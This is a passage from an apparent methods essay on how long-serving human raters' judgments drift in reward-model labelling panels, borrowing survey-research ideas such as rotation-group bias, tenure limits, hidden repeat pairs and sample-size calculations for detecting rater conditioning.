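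This pattern is called rotation-group bias. Krueger, Mas and Niu (2014), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that it had grown considerably, especially after the survey's 1994 redesign. Nonresponse rose at the same time and could account for up to 45% of the jump in bias. But people who answered all eight interviews showed a similar decline in unemployment, so missing interviews are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

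Conditioning could also explain the bias, since experienced respondents were less likely to report looking for work. But the same pattern appeared among people who had just become unemployed, whom the survey had not asked about job search the month before. Krueger and colleagues therefore doubt that repeated questions about job search are the main cause. Canada interviews people for six months in a row without this bias, so repeated interviewing doesn't always cause it.

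Rotation revealed the gap, but the researchers could not tell which group was right. The earlier groups tracked two other measures of economic slack somewhat better, yet giving those groups more weight did not clearly improve predictions of inflation or growth. *An Evaluation of Design-based Properties of Different Composite Estimators* (2018) warns that correcting the bias with rotation data would require an arbitrary choice unless someone also ran a re-interview experiment.

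A steady bias leaves month-to-month changes intact, as the designers of the New York inflation survey argued, but a reward model learns from the level, not the changes. Suppose a clonidine panel always has four equal groups, and working on the panel has shifted their answers 0, 4, 8 and 8 points towards A. The panel's figure will be 5 points too high every month. If the profession is evenly divided, the panel will show 55% for A, and the tuned model will give A 60% of the time with the earlier settings. The bias in the American unemployment survey has also grown over time, so even month-to-month changes can be biased.

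Rotation is more useful if the developer keeps each group's labels separate and gives all the groups the same kind of work. The American survey usually conducts the first and fifth interviews in person and the others by telephone, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of the telephone. If a developer saved its hardest questions for its longest-serving physicians, it would be just as hard to distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of harder questions. Assigning questions at random avoids this problem, but it means that beginners get some hard questions.

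Okubo shows that if new groups join every four months, researchers can't tell from monthly averages whether conditioning levels off after, say, two months or three. He recommends irregular gaps, such as intakes in months 1, 5 and 8, with at least three months of follow-up for the last group. Even with this schedule, averages alone show only where the effect speeds up or slows down, not its overall slope.

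### Shorter service and longer breaks

A limit on tenure is meant to remove panel members before the work has changed them much. Brtnikova and colleagues replaced each of their physician networks after about two years. Response rates were still above 60% after four surveys but fell below that after the fifth and sixth. This supports limiting tenure to reduce nonresponse, but it doesn't show that a limit reduces conditioning.

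How much a shorter term limit helps depends on how quickly members change. Suppose labelling eventually moves every member 10 points towards A, and 63% of the remaining change happens each month. If members join and leave at a steady rate, the panel is off by an average of 9.2 points with a 12-month limit and 8.3 points with a 6-month limit. If the first 63% of the change takes a year instead, the figures are 3.7 and 2.1 points. The American inflation survey, with its large drop after one interview, looks more like the fast case.

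Halving the limit on how long physicians serve doubles recruitment, so a panel of 40 with a six-month limit needs 80 new physicians a year. The shorter limit also means physicians leave just as they have become good at finding errors in long answers.

Breaks might keep more of that skill. Conditioning tends to be stronger when surveys are close together, so Hillygus and Snell suggest interviewing people less often if conditioning is a concern. A developer would then need more physicians who each work less, and some would need to relearn the guidelines after each break. Hillygus and Snell also point out that sharing a study's findings with members to keep them interested may condition them. A data firm that sends its raters examples of excellent answers between projects would risk conditioning them too.

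### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats are the cheapest of these safeguards. A developer could save 20 pairs that every member judged in the first week, then mix them into ordinary work months later. With 40 members, this gives 800 repeats, which is only 4% of a 20,000-label project and close to the about 850 needed to estimate a net shift to within 3 points. The developer could also give the same pairs to each new intake to compare it with earlier ones.

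Repeated pairs reveal random inconsistency and drift among members who stay, but not how departed members would have answered or any change that happened before the first judgment. The pairs have to stay out of training sessions, and they will become less relevant as models improve.

Members shouldn't see their earlier choices. Some official surveys remind people of their previous answer and ask whether it still holds, which reduces false reports of change. But Hillygus and Snell note that people may simply agree that nothing has changed. A developer looking for drift would then miss it.

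### How many raters a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether long-serving raters choose the cautious answer 10 percentage points more often than fresh ones. Individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 20^2}{10^2} \approx 63$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

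The figure of 63 assumes that each person gives enough labels to measure her own rate precisely. The number needed per group rises to 67 with 100 labels each, 80 with 20, and 392 with one, so labels beyond the first hundred or so per person barely reduce it. *Standing orders for influenza and pneumococcal polysaccharide vaccination*, a physician survey with one yes-or-no answer per person, required 408 per group for the same 10-point difference.

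Few known panels are large enough. ClinAlign had three physicians and InstructGPT about 40 contractors. A panel with 20 fresh and 20 long-serving members could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. A developer with 40 long-serving members would need 146 fresh ones to detect a difference of 10 points. With 31 or fewer long-serving members, no number of fresh ones would be enough. OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians could supply 63 long-serving members, if that many have stayed, but OpenAI would still have to recruit the fresh ones.

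The required group size depends heavily on the assumed spread. With the intraclass correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the standard deviation is about 16 points and 40 people per group would be enough. Where written criteria leave less room for taste, as in HealthBench, the standard deviation might be 7 points and about eight people per group could be enough. Detecting a 3-point shift with the original spread takes nearly 700 people per group.

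Measuring the same people twice gives a much more precise estimate of change than measuring different people each time, because a physician who was unusually cautious in January will probably still be cautious in June. If the correlation between members' early and late rates is 0.8, their changes have a standard deviation of 12.6 points.

| Comparison | People needed to detect 10 points | What could still mislead |
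|---|---|---|
| Fresh and long-serving raters | 63 per group | Attrition |
| The same raters, early and late | 13 in total | Attrition, and changes in the whole profession |
| New recruits, assigned at random to work or wait | 26 per group | Attrition, and conditioning from the first session |

The third design is probably the best value. Everyone judges the same pairs twice, a few months apart, but half do no panel work in between. This adds the comparison group that the study of 25 annotators lacked. The developer has to plan this in advance and pay some recruits who do very little work. If much of the conditioning happens in the first session, both halves will share it and the comparison will understate the effect.

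### Beginners' mistakes and a division of labour

The main objection to fresh raters is that they make more mistakes, which is a serious problem for questions of fact. If three beginners are each right 80% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the three physicians in the earlier example, who were each right 90% of the time.

Random slips do less harm when the labels record preferences. Suppose 70% of physicians prefer A, but beginners mark the wrong answer by accident on 10% of pairs. Their labels will show 66% for A. If experienced raters never slip, but the work has moved their preferences 10 points towards A, their labels will show 80%. But slips can look like conditioning. If 80% of each group prefer A and only the beginners slip, the beginners' labels will show 74%, and the developer will see a 6-point gap although nobody's preference has changed.

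A developer can estimate the slip rate $e$ by including pairs in which one answer is plainly dangerous, and then correct the observed share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.10}{0.80} = 80\%$$

This works only if slips are random and equally common on ordinary pairs. Beginners who choose the longer answer because they haven't learned to check it will bias the result, however many there are. Practice with the software should help, as long as it doesn't also teach them which answers the developer likes. A physician who is new to labelling may have treated patients for 20 years, so she is a beginner at only part of the job.

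These differences suggest a mixed design, in which long-serving experts judge correctness and new or randomly sampled raters judge preference. For the clonidine question, the experts would check the facts, remove any unsafe answer, and estimate the chance that the father's dizziness is a sign of something dangerous. A second group would see that estimate and choose among the remaining answers. This group would be physicians from a register if the developer wanted the profession's sense of proportion, or patients and relatives if it wanted the users'. If the developer used rubrics, the experts could write the factual criteria and the second group could set the weights for length, tone and tolerance of risk.

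This would cost more than a single panel and take longer, and the developer would have to keep the two kinds of judgment separate in training, for example by treating safety as a requirement and fitting the reward model only to choices among answers that pass. The experts' tastes could still affect which answers pass. If years of labelling have taught them to regard any advice to wait as unsafe, they will remove answer B before the second group sees it. To check for this, the developer could mix a random tenth of the rejected answers with answers that passed, send them to new physicians, and count how many of the rejected answers those physicians would allow.
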